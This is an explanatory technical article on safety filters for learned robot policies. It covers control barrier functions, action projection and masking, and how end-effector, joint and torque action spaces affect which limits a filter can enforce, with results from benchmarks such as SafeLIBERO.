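# Safety filters for learned robot policies, and how torque, joint and end-effector action spaces change what they can enforce

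## From a policy's output to a safe command

A safety filter is software that runs between a robot's controller and its motors. It checks each command against a set of limits and changes or replaces any command that would break one. The limits may concern the robot itself (how far a joint can turn, how fast, with how much torque) or its surroundings, such as a table top or a person's arm. Much of the current interest in filters comes from learned policies, which are neural networks trained to map observations to robot commands, either by imitation or by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward). The most general of them are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot motions. Learned policies can be versatile, but their training does not guarantee that a particular output is safe.

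Engineers can try to train a policy to be safe by penalizing unsafe behavior, but the penalty is hard to tune. In an early experiment, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017, *OptLayer*) trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target near an obstacle and subtracted points for every collision. With a penalty of 20 points, the network never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with 1,000 it kept the arm near its starting pose instead of reaching for the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the larger one halved the number of collisions. Even the well-tuned policies had to collide many times to learn. A filter removes the limit from the score and enforces it on every command, during and after training.

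### The control stack

When a VLA model controls a seven-joint arm, the network is the slowest part of the system. In the standard set-up of *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark that tests VLA models on altered robot hardware, the arm executes one action every 50 milliseconds (20 Hz). The network runs less often because each call produces an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot executes in order. Of the models in the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT runs once every eight actions, or every 400 milliseconds, and π0.5 runs once every five. Smaller networks can run at every step. In the reinforcement learning experiments in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (Gu, Holly and colleagues, 2016), the network controlled a seven-joint arm at 20 Hz.

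A typical action consists of seven numbers. In *StairVLA* (2026), three give the displacement of the end effector (the hand or tool at the tip of the arm), three give its rotation, and one gives the gripper opening. Software then converts the end effector's new pose into joint angles, a calculation called inverse kinematics, and passes these to the low-level controller, the fast loop that turns them into motor torques. The interface of the Franka arm, a seven-joint model common in research laboratories, accepts 1,000 commands a second, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*, and returns measured joint positions, velocities and torques at the same rate. At 20 Hz, one action therefore lasts 50 control cycles, and a chunk of eight actions lasts 400.

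Interpolation usually fills the gap between the policy's action rate and the robot's faster command rate. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) describes a VLA policy that outputs 25 actions a second for an arm that expects 125 commands a second, so the execution software divides each action into five equal sub-steps. In *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019) interpolated between 20 Hz policy actions for a controller that produced torques at 500 Hz.

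The arm's manufacturer adds checks at the lowest level of the control stack. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives joint 4 of the Franka Research 3 a range from −3.077 to −0.117 rad, a top speed of 2.62 rad/s and a maximum torque of 87 Nm. A command outside the necessary limits on position, velocity or acceleration aborts the motion, which protects the hardware but ends the task. A safety filter higher in the stack is meant to change the command early enough for the arm to continue.

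### Three action spaces and the relations between them

The action space is the physical quantity that a command specifies. An end-effector command gives a pose or velocity for the hand. A joint position or velocity command gives an angle or speed for each joint, and a joint torque command directly gives the turning force at each joint. Pose and position commands can be absolute or delta. *SPACE* (2026), a study of learning from data from many robots, defines an absolute command as one that specifies a target and a delta command as one that specifies a displacement.

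Two relations connect these quantities. Let q be the list of seven joint angles, with dots for rates of change in time, and let ν be the velocity of the end effector, three numbers for translation and three for rotation. Then

ν = J(q) q̇

where J(q), the Jacobian, is a matrix with six rows and seven columns whose entries depend on the posture of the arm. Seven joint speeds go in and six numbers come out, so many different joint velocities produce the same hand velocity. They differ by motions in the null space, which move the joints and leave the hand still. Anyone who holds on to a door handle and swings an elbow up and down is making such a motion. An end-effector command therefore does not say where the elbow goes; the low-level controller decides that.

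The other relation is the equation of motion of a chain of rigid bodies:

M(q) q̈ + c(q, q̇) + g(q) = τ

Here τ is the list of joint torques, M(q) is the mass matrix (how much inertia each joint has to move in the present posture), c contains the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, and g is the load from gravity. A torque sets an acceleration, which takes time to change the arm's velocity and then its position. This delay matters a lot for filtering.

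The motors of a torque-controlled arm receive torques whatever the policy's action space. Martín-Martín and colleagues wrote out the conversions. A torque action passes through unchanged. For a joint velocity action, the controller multiplies the velocity error by a gain. For a joint position action, it acts like a spring and damper, M [k₁(q_target − q) − k₂q̇]. For an end-effector pose, it computes the force and moment F that would pull the hand towards the target and converts them to torques with the transposed Jacobian, τ = JᵀF.

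Most learned policies work near the top of this stack. Morton and Pavone (2025) observe in *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* that these policies often output end-effector motions, and that human operators often command only the hand when recording demonstrations. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that learned methods for tasks with sustained contact, such as insertion or grinding, mostly output poses, forces or stiffness settings, and seldom raw torques. But a safe hand command can produce an unsafe arm motion, e.g. when the elbow swings into a shelf. The level at which to filter commands is therefore a separate choice from the level at which the policy outputs them.

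### From potential fields to shields

Khatib (1986) used artificial potential fields to move collision avoidance from the slow planning stage into real-time control. Obstacles exert an imaginary repulsive force on the arm, and the goal attracts it. The method is simple and fast, but Morton and Pavone note that the arm can oscillate near obstacles or at high speed, that the field can disturb motions far from danger, and that the arm can get stuck where the forces cancel unless the field is carefully tuned.

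Early robot learning relied on cruder safeguards. Gu and colleagues capped the speed of every joint, set strict position limits and drew a bounding sphere around the workspace. When the commanded joint velocities would have carried the hand out of the sphere, their software projected the command onto the sphere's surface and added a small correction towards the center. This was enough for experiments without contact, but those with contact needed further rules of thumb. Similar clipping is still in use. *StairVLA*, for example, limits each step to 0.05 m and 0.20 rad and each joint to 25 degrees a second. Such caps take little computation and are predictable, but they don't account for the robot's surroundings, so a 5 cm step is allowed whether the hand is half a meter or 1 cm above the table.

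Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, took the idea of a shield from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Their algorithm computes the shield in advance from a written specification and a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe ones. Either way, it should block only actions that could endanger the system. In one of their examples, a car is heading for a cliff and has to brake long before the edge. The shield must therefore rule out every state from which going over has become unavoidable, even if the state looks harmless.

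### Replacement, projection and masking

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) states this requirement in general form. An action is verified safe if every state it can lead to satisfies the limits and has at least one verified safe action. By induction, a robot that starts in such a state and takes only verified safe actions stays safe. The proof needs a model that covers everything the real system can do, including errors and disturbances.

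The designer chooses how the filter handles an action that fails the check. Suppose that a joint with a rated speed of 2.62 rad/s may currently approach its stop at no more than 1 rad/s, and that the policy outputs 2 rad/s. Action replacement replaces the output with a fallback, usually from a failsafe controller that brings the arm to rest. Action projection returns the nearest safe action, here 1 rad/s, and leaves the commands for the other six joints unchanged if they are within their limits. Action masking shrinks the range of actions available to the policy. In the simple version for continuous actions that Krasowski and colleagues propose, the full range from −2.62 to 2.62 is rescaled to −1 to 1, so the output of 2 becomes 0.76. This also slows commands that were already safe (0.5 rad/s becomes 0.19), and because the two ranges must share a center, it slows motion away from the stop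 as much as motion towards it.

Krasowski and colleagues compared action replacement, projection and masking on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. That result does not carry over easily to a robot arm. Both tasks involve stabilization, so a safe fallback also largely accomplishes the task, whereas an arm that stops short of a cup has failed to pick it up. Only three of the 47 studies in their survey dealt with robotic manipulation. Two used projection, one used replacement and none used masking. In one of the projection studies, Pham and colleagues added an optimization layer to a neural network to compute the action closest to the network's output within the limits of an industrial arm.

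*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides a safety filter into a monitor that measures how close the system is to danger, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how to intervene. It notes that most existing filters intervene in an all-or-nothing way, whether by replacement or projection.

### The barrier condition

Projection needs a precise description of which commands are safe right now. For arms, the most common one is the control barrier function (CBF). *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account. Let x be the robot's state, and choose a smooth function h(x) that is positive within the safety limit and zero exactly at it. The safe set is the set of states with h(x) ≥ 0. It is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves, and most of the literature on filters defines "safe"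 in exactly this way.

In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that the set is invariant precisely when h is not decreasing at any point of the boundary, i.e. ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. As a rule for a robot this is too late, since it allows full speed up to the edge and then demands an instant stop. The CBF condition extends the rule to the interior:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh with a constant gain γ. Far from the limit h may fall quickly, close to it only slowly, and at the limit not at all. The proof for this case takes one line. The rate of change of h multiplied by e^(γt) is (ḣ + γh)e^(γt), which the condition makes non-negative, so h(t) can never be less than h(0)e^(−γt), and that is never negative. If noise or a modeling error pushes the robot slightly outside, h is negative and the same inequality forces it to rise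 again.

To turn the condition into a filter, write the robot's dynamics as ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u, where u is the command. By the chain rule, ḣ = ∇h · (f + Gu). This is linear in u, so the safe commands lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the nearest one to the policy's nominal command u_nom solves

minimize ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h · (f + Gu) ≥ −α(h)

This is a quadratic program (QP), an optimization with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, which computers solve very quickly. Each additional limit adds a linear constraint. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated the method on cruise control and lane keeping in cars before it spread to robot arms. A predictive filter, the other common form of projection, uses a model to plan several steps ahead, whereas the CBF uses only the present rate of change.

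For a single joint commanded by velocity, h = q_max − q can be the angle left before the stop. Then ḣ = −q̇, and the condition becomes q̇ ≤ γ(q_max − q). With 0.1 rad left and a gain γ of 10 per second, the joint may move towards its stop at up to 1 rad/s. The filter reduces a command of 2 rad/s to 1 rad/s, but doesn't change a command of 0.5 rad/s or any command away from the stop. At 0.05 rad, the cap is 0.5 rad/s. When the joint is more than 0.262 rad (about 15 degrees) from the stop, the cap exceeds the rated speed of 2.62 rad/s and the filter has no effect.

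In theory, the designer can choose any positive gain for an ideal velocity-controlled joint, but real joints have limited deceleration. The formula that Franka Robotics publishes for joint 4 accounts for this, and permits only about 0.54 rad/s when the joint is 0.1 rad from its limit. At that distance, a filter with a gain of 10 would allow up to 1 rad/s, which the arm's interface does not accept.

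The filter must also run often enough. If it ran once per 50-millisecond action, a joint moving at 1 rad/s would cover half of the remaining 0.1 rad before the next check. If it ran once per 400-millisecond chunk, the joint would be 0.3 rad past its limit by the next check. Besides a correct optimization, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls for up-to-date state estimates with known error bounds, a correction that the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the solver fails. It also proposes giving each action chunk an expiry time, after which the robot may not execute it without a new check.

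### Relative degree

The calculation for the joint worked because the command appeared in the first derivative of h, but a torque command appears only in the second. The first derivative of q_max − q is −q̇, which the torque cannot change instantaneously. The second is −q̈, which depends on the torque through the equation of motion. The relative degree of a limit is the number of times h must be differentiated with respect to time before the command u appears, or the smallest r for which ∂h⁽ʳ⁾/∂u ≠ 0. The joint limit has relative degree 1 under velocity control and 2 under torque control.

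The basic QP works only for relative degree 1. At degree 2 the term ∇h · G is zero, the command drops out of the constraint, and the solver has nothing to adjust. The usual remedy is a higher-order barrier, which puts a condition on the position and velocity together. Morton and Pavone classify the common limits of an arm in this way:

| Limit | Filter acts on joint velocity | Filter acts on joint torque |
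|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |
| Joint velocity | Direct bound | Barrier, degree 1 |
| Joint torque | Not available | Direct bound |
| End-effector position | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |
| End-effector velocity | Direct bound | Barrier, degree 1 |
| End-effector force and moment | Not available | Direct bound |
| Collision | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |
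| Singularity (a posture in which the hand cannot move in some direction) | Barrier, degree 1 | Barrier, degree 2 |

Every limit on position or velocity is harder to enforce when the filter acts on torques instead of velocities, because the command is one more integration away from the limited quantity. But a torque filter can directly control torque and the force that the hand is commanded to exert. A velocity filter cannot, because the low-level controller chooses the torque after the filter has run.

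## Filtering end-effector commands

The most direct place for a filter is right after the policy, where it acts on the commanded hand motion. *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) notes that VLA models output this motion as either continuous numbers or discrete codes. A filter at this level uses only the network's output, so engineers can add it to a finished model without retraining. It also needs no data on the arm's masses or inertias, because it treats the hand as a body that moves at the commanded velocity. Under this assumption, a limit on distance has a relative degree of 1. Because cameras locate obstacles in the same three-dimensional space as the command, the filter can compare the two without a model of the joints.

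### From a camera image to a corrected velocity

In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built AEGIS, which they describe as the first filter to apply CBFs to a VLA model. Suppose the robot is told to pick up a black bowl, but a red milk carton is in the way. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to obstruct the arm. This step separates the carton, which the hand must avoid, from the bowl, which it must touch. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects from a text description, then draws a box around the carton, and depth cameras convert the pixels in the box into points in space. The software merges the points from two cameras, discards the 20% farthest from their center and keeps the largest cluster.

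AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points. A second ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the hand. There is no simple formula for the distance between two ellipsoids, so AEGIS places a plane against the hand's ellipsoid and measures how far beyond it the obstacle lies:

h = n · (p_ob − p_hand) − r_hand(n) − r_ob(n)

Here n is the direction perpendicular to the plane, p_ob and p_hand are the centers of the ellipsoids, and r(n) is how far each ellipsoid extends from its center in that direction. If h is positive, the plane separates the ellipsoids, so they cannot be touching. A badly tilted plane makes h smaller than the real gap, so the estimate is conservative. AEGIS turns the plane as the hand moves to keep h close to the shortest distance between the ellipsoids.

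The last step is the QP with the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −10h. In the simulation, the hand moves at 0.2 m/s for each unit of action. If the centers are 12 cm apart, and the hand extends 6 cm and the carton 5 cm towards each other, the gap h is 1 cm. The hand may then approach at no more than 0.1 m/s, which is an action of 0.5. If the policy outputs 1 towards the carton and 0.6 sideways, the filter lowers the 1 to 0.5 and keeps the 0.6, so the hand slides past. At 20 Hz, one step at this approach speed closes half of the gap, and the next check halves the permitted speed.

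Hu and colleagues prove that the hand cannot hit the obstacle if the hand starts clear of it, the vision-language model names the right object, and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The proof covers only one obstacle and one part of the robot. Full enclosure is hard to ensure because the ellipsoid is fitted only around the points that survive the filtering, and some of the discarded 20% may belong to the carton.

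### Results on SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO. It extends LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the arm rarely meets an obstacle. They took 16 tasks from four LIBERO suites (Spatial, Goal, Object and the multi-step suite Long) and made two versions of each. At Level I an everyday object stands close to the target, and at Level II it blocks the path. Each of the 32 resulting scenes has 50 random layouts, for a total of 1,600 episodes. A collision counts against the policy but does not end the episode.

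With the policy restricted to translation, AEGIS raised the share of π0.5's episodes without a collision from 18.7% to 77.9%, and task success from 50.9% to 68.1%. With the full action space, which includes rotation, the results were as follows:

| Suite | No collision, π0.5 alone | No collision, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
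| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose in three suites because a collision can ruin the task, for instance when a toppled obstacle hides the target. It fell on long tasks, and Hu and colleagues observed that corrections can push the arm into positions that are rare in the training data.

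The correction takes 0.356 ms per step on a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card, less than 2% of the control cycle. Naming and locating the hazard takes far longer, but AEGIS does this only once, at the start of an episode. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, timed a similar pipeline on a laptop and measured about 1.1 seconds for naming and 0.46 seconds for detection.

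Collisions still occurred in 22% of the translation-only episodes and 31% of those with full actions. Hu and colleagues attribute most of them to perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. They also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, in two tasks with two obstacle set-ups each. With AEGIS, the arm avoided obstacles that it hit under the unfiltered policy, but they show this in a video and don't report success rates.

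### Hazards that move

AEGIS fits an ellipsoid to the hazard at the start of an episode, so the ellipsoid is in the wrong place once the hazard moves. Agarwal and Raghunathan kept most of AEGIS and added a tracker based on sparse optical flow. The tracker picks a grid of pixels on the hazard, follows them between video frames, and moves the center of the ellipsoid by their median displacement, without changing its shape or orientation. It runs every fifth control step, and each update takes 3.1 ms on the laptop's CPU.

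They tested the tracker in simulation with a hazard that moved 30 cm at 5 cm/s and then stopped. The unfiltered policy disturbed the hazard in 46.0% of episodes. A filter that used only the hazard's starting position reduced this to 30.3%, one that used the tracker to 22.4%, and one that used exact geometry and motion from the simulator to 18.4%. Tracking therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement that exact information gave over the starting position alone. The collision rate varied little, from 22.8% to 24.8%, when the tracker ran every 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps, but reached 30.0% when it ran every 80 steps, or four seconds.

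Repeating the detection at fixed intervals gave 30.1%, no real improvement over using the outdated position. To avoid jumping to another object, the software accepted a new detection only within 5 cm of the last accepted one, so it rejected correct detections after larger movements. Across six conditions, five with a moving hazard and one with a stationary hazard, the complete filter reduced collisions from 65.6% to 27.3%. The share of episodes that the arm completed without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%.

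Another weakness of asking a vision-language model to identify the hazard is that the filter ignores every object the model does not name. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies the target and treats everything else as an obstacle. It finds the target from the policy's attention weights, which determine how much a transformer network draws on each part of its input. A transformer computes many sets of these weights in parallel, in units called heads. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads of π0.5 in four episodes and selected the one that put the most weight on the object the arm was approaching (head 3 of layer 12).

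At every control step, their filter adds up the attention on each object over the last few frames and divides it by the object's area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly higher than the rest, the filter removes it from the list of obstacles. Otherwise, every object remains an obstacle, including the target. The QP then has one constraint for each obstacle, and if it has no solution, the hand stops.

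Park and colleagues compared the attention-guided filter with a baseline like AEGIS that received the obstacle's true position and identity at the start of the episode and never updated them. With static obstacles, the robot collided in 27% of episodes with the attention-guided filter and 21% with the baseline, averaged over the four suites and both levels. On a new level with moving obstacles, the rates were 27% and 71%. Because the baseline did not track positions, we can't tell how much of this large gain comes from attention itself.

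Reading the attention takes only 0.8 ms. But finding the objects in each new image, computing their positions and solving the larger QP bring the total to 49.3 ms, almost all of the 50 ms between two actions at 20 Hz. The very short computation time that Hu and colleagues report for the correction thus depends on perceiving the scene only once.

### Correcting whole chunks

VLA models output actions in chunks, but AEGIS corrects each action separately. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, argue that this can make the arm jitter, because the filter overreacts to small local changes. Their paper is mainly a benchmark of how safely VLA models act on their own. An appendix adds a filter that optimizes all H actions of a chunk together:

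minimize Σ‖u_k − u_k,nom‖² + λ Σ‖u_k − u_(k−1)‖² + ρ Σ ξ_k
subject to h_(k+1) ≥ (1 − γ) h_k − ξ_k and ξ_k ≥ 0

The first sum keeps the chunk close to the policy's output, and the second penalizes abrupt changes between consecutive actions. The constraint is the discrete-time barrier condition, which lets h fall by at most a fraction γ of its value per step. The slack variables ξ_k guarantee that the optimization has a solution by allowing violations, with a penalty weighted by ρ. The robot can therefore leave the safe set when staying inside would increase the other terms by more than the penalty. In the one real-robot case that Cui and colleagues describe, the policy π0 had to move a bowl to a plate past a fragile bottle. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. This shows that the method can work on hardware, but not that it works better than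 correcting single actions.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the chunk while the network is still producing it. π0.5 generates actions by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into a chunk of ten actions. After each round, the software adds up the commanded velocities to predict the hand's path and checks the barrier condition at every point. If a point fails, the software takes less than a millisecond to compute the smallest change to the chunk's 30 translation values that restores the condition. The next round starts from the corrected chunk, so the network can adapt the rest of the motion to the detour.

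On SafeLIBERO, this method, which applies corrections during generation, avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The comparison is slightly uneven because English and colleagues took obstacle positions from the simulator, while their AEGIS figures match those published by Hu and colleagues, who used camera-based detection. Better hazard data could explain the small gain in avoidance. It is less likely to explain the results on long tasks, where the success rate was 76.8% for this method and 43.8% for AEGIS, although the two avoided collisions about equally often (82.5% and 79.6%).

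However, once the robot starts executing a chunk, a filter that acts only on whole chunks can't intervene until the next one. Ten actions at 20 Hz last half a second. In that time, a hazard moving at 5 cm/s travels 2.5 cm, and a person's hand can move much farther. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the chunk as a path to follow and filters the individual commands along it at a higher rate.

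### What a hand command leaves open

Except for Wilkinson and colleagues' filter, which acts on joint velocities, these filters act on the hand's motion, which doesn't fully determine the motion of the arm. The joint velocities that produce a hand velocity ν have the form

q̇ = J⁺ν + q̇₀, where J q̇₀ = 0

J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Jacobian, and J⁺ν is the joint velocity vector with the smallest norm that produces ν. The term q̇₀ is motion in the null space. On a seven-joint arm, this is the swing of the elbow, which the low-level controller determines after the filter has run. If the elbow is 20 cm from the line between shoulder and wrist and swings around that line at 0.5 rad/s, it moves at 10 cm/s. The hand's velocity stays at zero, so a filter that checks only the hand does not intervene.

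AEGIS does not constrain the elbow and forearm, which also move whenever the hand does. *WBAG* (2026), which proposes a filter for the whole arm, illustrates a case where AEGIS keeps the hand away from an obstacle but a link farther up the arm hits it. SafeLIBERO probably understates this problem. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the collision risks in its scenes mostly involve the hand, so protecting the rest of the arm improves a filter's results little there.

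Joint-limit violations and singularities can't be identified from an end-effector command without considering the inverse kinematics. For example, if an arm with two 40 cm links moves its hand straight away from the shoulder at 0.1 m/s, the elbow turns at about 0.35 rad/s when bent at a right angle. When the elbow is 10 degrees from straight, the same command requires 2.9 rad/s, more than the 2.62 rad/s that joint 4 of the Franka Research 3 can reach. *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) credits relative end-effector actions with better generalization and more efficient use of training data than absolute joint angles, but lists their dependence on inverse kinematics as a drawback and judges them too imprecise and unsafe for industrial settings.

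A filter on end-effector commands can't limit torque either. A command to move down at 5 cm/s is the same in free air as when the hand is already pressing on a table, where the controller converts it into force. *LIBERO-Safety* includes a maximum force between the gripper and delicate objects among its safety limits. A barrier on distance can keep the hand away from such an object, but it can't limit how hard the hand presses once the task requires contact.

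### Guarding the wrist and forearm

Agarwal and Raghunathan extended the protection up the arm without changing what the filter acts on. They placed five ellipsoids on the robot, one on the gripper, one on the wrist and three overlapping ones along the forearm. Each adds one constraint to the QP. To write these constraints in terms of the hand command u, the filter must know how each link moves when the hand does, and it estimates this with the map

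G_k = J_k J_ee⁺

J_ee⁺ first converts the hand command into the smallest joint velocities that produce it. J_k, the Jacobian at the center of ellipsoid k, then converts those velocities into the ellipsoid's motion. The barrier program with all five ellipsoids takes 2.2 ms or less in 99% of steps on the laptop's CPU.

The arm may not move the link as the map predicts. If the controller adds a null-space motion q̇₀, the link's actual velocity is G_k u + J_k q̇₀, and the filter accounts only for the first term. The second term is zero for the gripper, because null-space motion by definition leaves the hand still, but it can be considerable for the forearm and even larger for the elbow. Agarwal and Raghunathan put no ellipsoid on the elbow or the upper arm, so the parts for which the map would be least reliable are unprotected.

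Extending the filter from the hand alone to include the wrist and forearm reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%. The comparison ran all 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes twice, with the same perception and controller. When the filter received the exact geometry of the hazards, the same change reduced collisions from 21.94% to 14.44%. The benefit is much smaller than that of filtering the hand in the first place. Task success fell from 65.62% to 61.62%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

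The benchmark counts a collision whenever the hazard moves more than 1 mm. Agarwal and Raghunathan recalculated the results with a 10 mm threshold, and the advantage of the wider coverage shrank only from 6.12 to 5.12 percentage points, so most of it did not come from light touches. The remaining collisions were also milder, moving the hazard by a median of 32.5 mm, compared with 147.7 mm without a filter.

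They then tested the complete system, including the tracker, on an SO-101, a small tabletop arm. In four placement tasks with four episodes each, the arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed 11 placements with the filter and 13 without it. The sample is small, and conditions varied because a person moved the hazard by hand. The SO-101 has only five joints besides the gripper, too few for the elbow to swing freely while the gripper stays in place, so the trials do not test how well the map works on a seven-joint arm.

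Adding constraints also makes it more likely that no hand command satisfies all of them. In that case, Agarwal and Raghunathan's software logs the event and executes the policy's original command, which removes the protection when the arm is most closely surrounded. Park and colleagues' emergency stop is safer around static obstacles, but it doesn't protect the arm from an object moving towards it.

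A filter on end-effector commands can protect a held object more easily than the elbow. The object moves rigidly with the hand, so the hand command determines its velocity regardless of null-space motion, and the filter can cover it with additional geometry. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests on SafeLIBERO, a whole-arm filter avoided collisions in 76.7% of episodes when it ignored held objects and in 91.2% when it included them. That filter acts on joint velocities, but the improvement from including held objects does not depend on acting at the joint level.

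The choice of command space matters more for the links above the wrist. A filter that can change only the six numbers of the hand command has to pull the hand off its path to move the forearm away from a glass, even when swinging the elbow would be enough. Park and colleagues, whose filter covers only the hand, conclude that protecting the whole arm requires either a model of the low-level controller or a filter at a lower level.

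## Filtering joint positions and velocities

An arm's joint angles q determine where every link is, how far each joint is from its stop, and how close the arm is to a singularity. A filter that changes joint commands can therefore enforce a limit on any of these. If the policy outputs end-effector motions, the filter runs after inverse kinematics has converted them to joint commands, which specify how the elbow will move. The filter can then compute the velocity of a point on link k as J_k q̇, where J_k is the Jacobian for that point. A filter on end-effector commands can only estimate this velocity.

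When the command u is a joint velocity, the simplest model of the arm is q̇ = u, so every position limit has relative degree 1. The filter needs the arm's geometry and the positions of the obstacles, but no masses or inertias. It also needs a low-level controller that carries out the commanded motion.

### A barrier program for the whole arm

Morton and Pavone apply control barrier functions to joint velocities. Their software first computes the hand velocity that would reduce the error in the hand's pose, then adds a null-space motion that draws the arm towards a preferred posture, which gives the nominal joint velocity q̇_nom. A quadratic program then finds the joint velocity nearest to q̇_nom that satisfies all the barrier conditions.

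The result depends on how the program measures "nearest". The plain sum of squared joint changes treats 0.1 rad/s at the shoulder like 0.1 rad/s at the wrist. But if the hand is 70 cm from the shoulder's axis and 20 cm from the wrist's, the first change moves it at 7 cm/s and the second at 2 cm/s. Morton and Pavone simulated a hand at the edge of its permitted region while its target moved farther outside. With the plain joint cost, the hand tracked its task worse than necessary. With a cost on hand motion alone, the hand did well but the rest of the arm made needless movements. Their program counts both:

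minimize ‖W_j N (q̇ − q̇_nom)‖² + ‖W_o J (q̇ − q̇_nom)‖²
subject to ∇h_i · q̇ ≥ −α(h_i) for every limit i

The matrix N extracts the null-space part of a joint velocity, so the first term measures the change to the elbow's swing and the second measures the change to the hand's motion. Morton and Pavone call such an objective task-consistent. Raising the weights W_o relative to W_j penalizes changes to the hand's motion more heavily, so if the forearm approaches a glass, the solver avoids it mostly by swinging the elbow.

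Each type of limit needs its own barriers. Each joint has two that keep it away from its stops, so a seven-joint arm has 14. For collisions, 21 spheres cover the arm, and each pairing of an arm sphere with an obstacle sphere has a barrier equal to the gap between them. For singularities, a barrier keeps the manipulability index above a small threshold. This index is the product of the six singular values of J, which are the factors by which J converts joint motion into hand motion along different directions. At a singularity, one of these values is zero, so the index is also zero.

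The program is fast enough for a 1,000 Hz interface. With 168 barriers for a Franka arm, it ran 3,210 times a second on average on a small desktop computer. In a cluttered scene with 50 obstacle spheres, it had more than 1,000 barriers and still ran at well above 100 Hz. These results are from simulation, and Morton and Pavone leave hardware tests to future work.

With so many limits, there may be no joint velocity that satisfies them all. For example, a link between two obstacles may have to move away from both at once. Morton and Pavone's optimization program then allows violations at a high penalty. In their experience this usually works, but it no longer guarantees safety. Joint speed limits cause a similar problem, because a barrier constraint may require the robot to retreat faster than its motors can move it.

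### Moving along the constraint manifold

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) replaces the optimization with a change of coordinates. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, set out its theory. They write each limit as k(q) ≤ 0 and add a slack variable μ ≥ 0, which turns the inequality into an equation:

k(q) + μ = 0

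For a joint with k = q − q_max, μ is the angle left before the stop. The pairs (q, μ) that satisfy k + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0, form a smooth surface called the constraint manifold, and every point on it gives a safe posture. ATACOM treats the policy's output u as coordinates along the directions tangent to this surface. Motion in these directions stays on the surface, so any output produces a safe motion, even a random one early in training.

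The slack changes at the rate μ̇ = α(μ)u_μ, where α(0) = 0, so it can approach zero but can't reach it in finite time. The full command is

(q̇, u_μ) = −J_u⁺ψ − λJ_u⁺(k + μ) + B u

J_u describes how the joint velocities q̇ and the slack input u_μ change the left side of the equation, and the columns of B span the tangent directions. The robot executes only q̇. The first term compensates for changes the arm doesn't cause, such as an obstacle approaching. Liu and colleagues switch this term off when the obstacle moves away, since the arm would otherwise follow the obstacle. The second term is zero as long as the limit holds, and pulls the arm back if a disturbance has pushed it past the limit.

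For one joint, B u is the policy's output multiplied by α/√(1 + α²). With α(μ) = e^(10μ) − 1, one of the forms that Liu and colleagues propose, an output of 2 rad/s passes almost unchanged at 0.3 rad from the stop. It falls to 1.73 rad/s at 0.1 rad and 0.21 rad/s at 0.01 rad. The same factor applies to motion away from the stop, so the joint also leaves the limit more slowly than it would under a barrier filter.

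Standard matrix routines can return different tangent directions for two almost identical postures, and the same network output would then suddenly move the arm another way. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues rotate the set of directions at every step to align it as closely as possible with the original joint axes. The original method also squared the slack variable μ, so one posture corresponded to more than one value of μ, which made the directions ambiguous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) describes this ambiguity and introduces a new slack variable to remove it.

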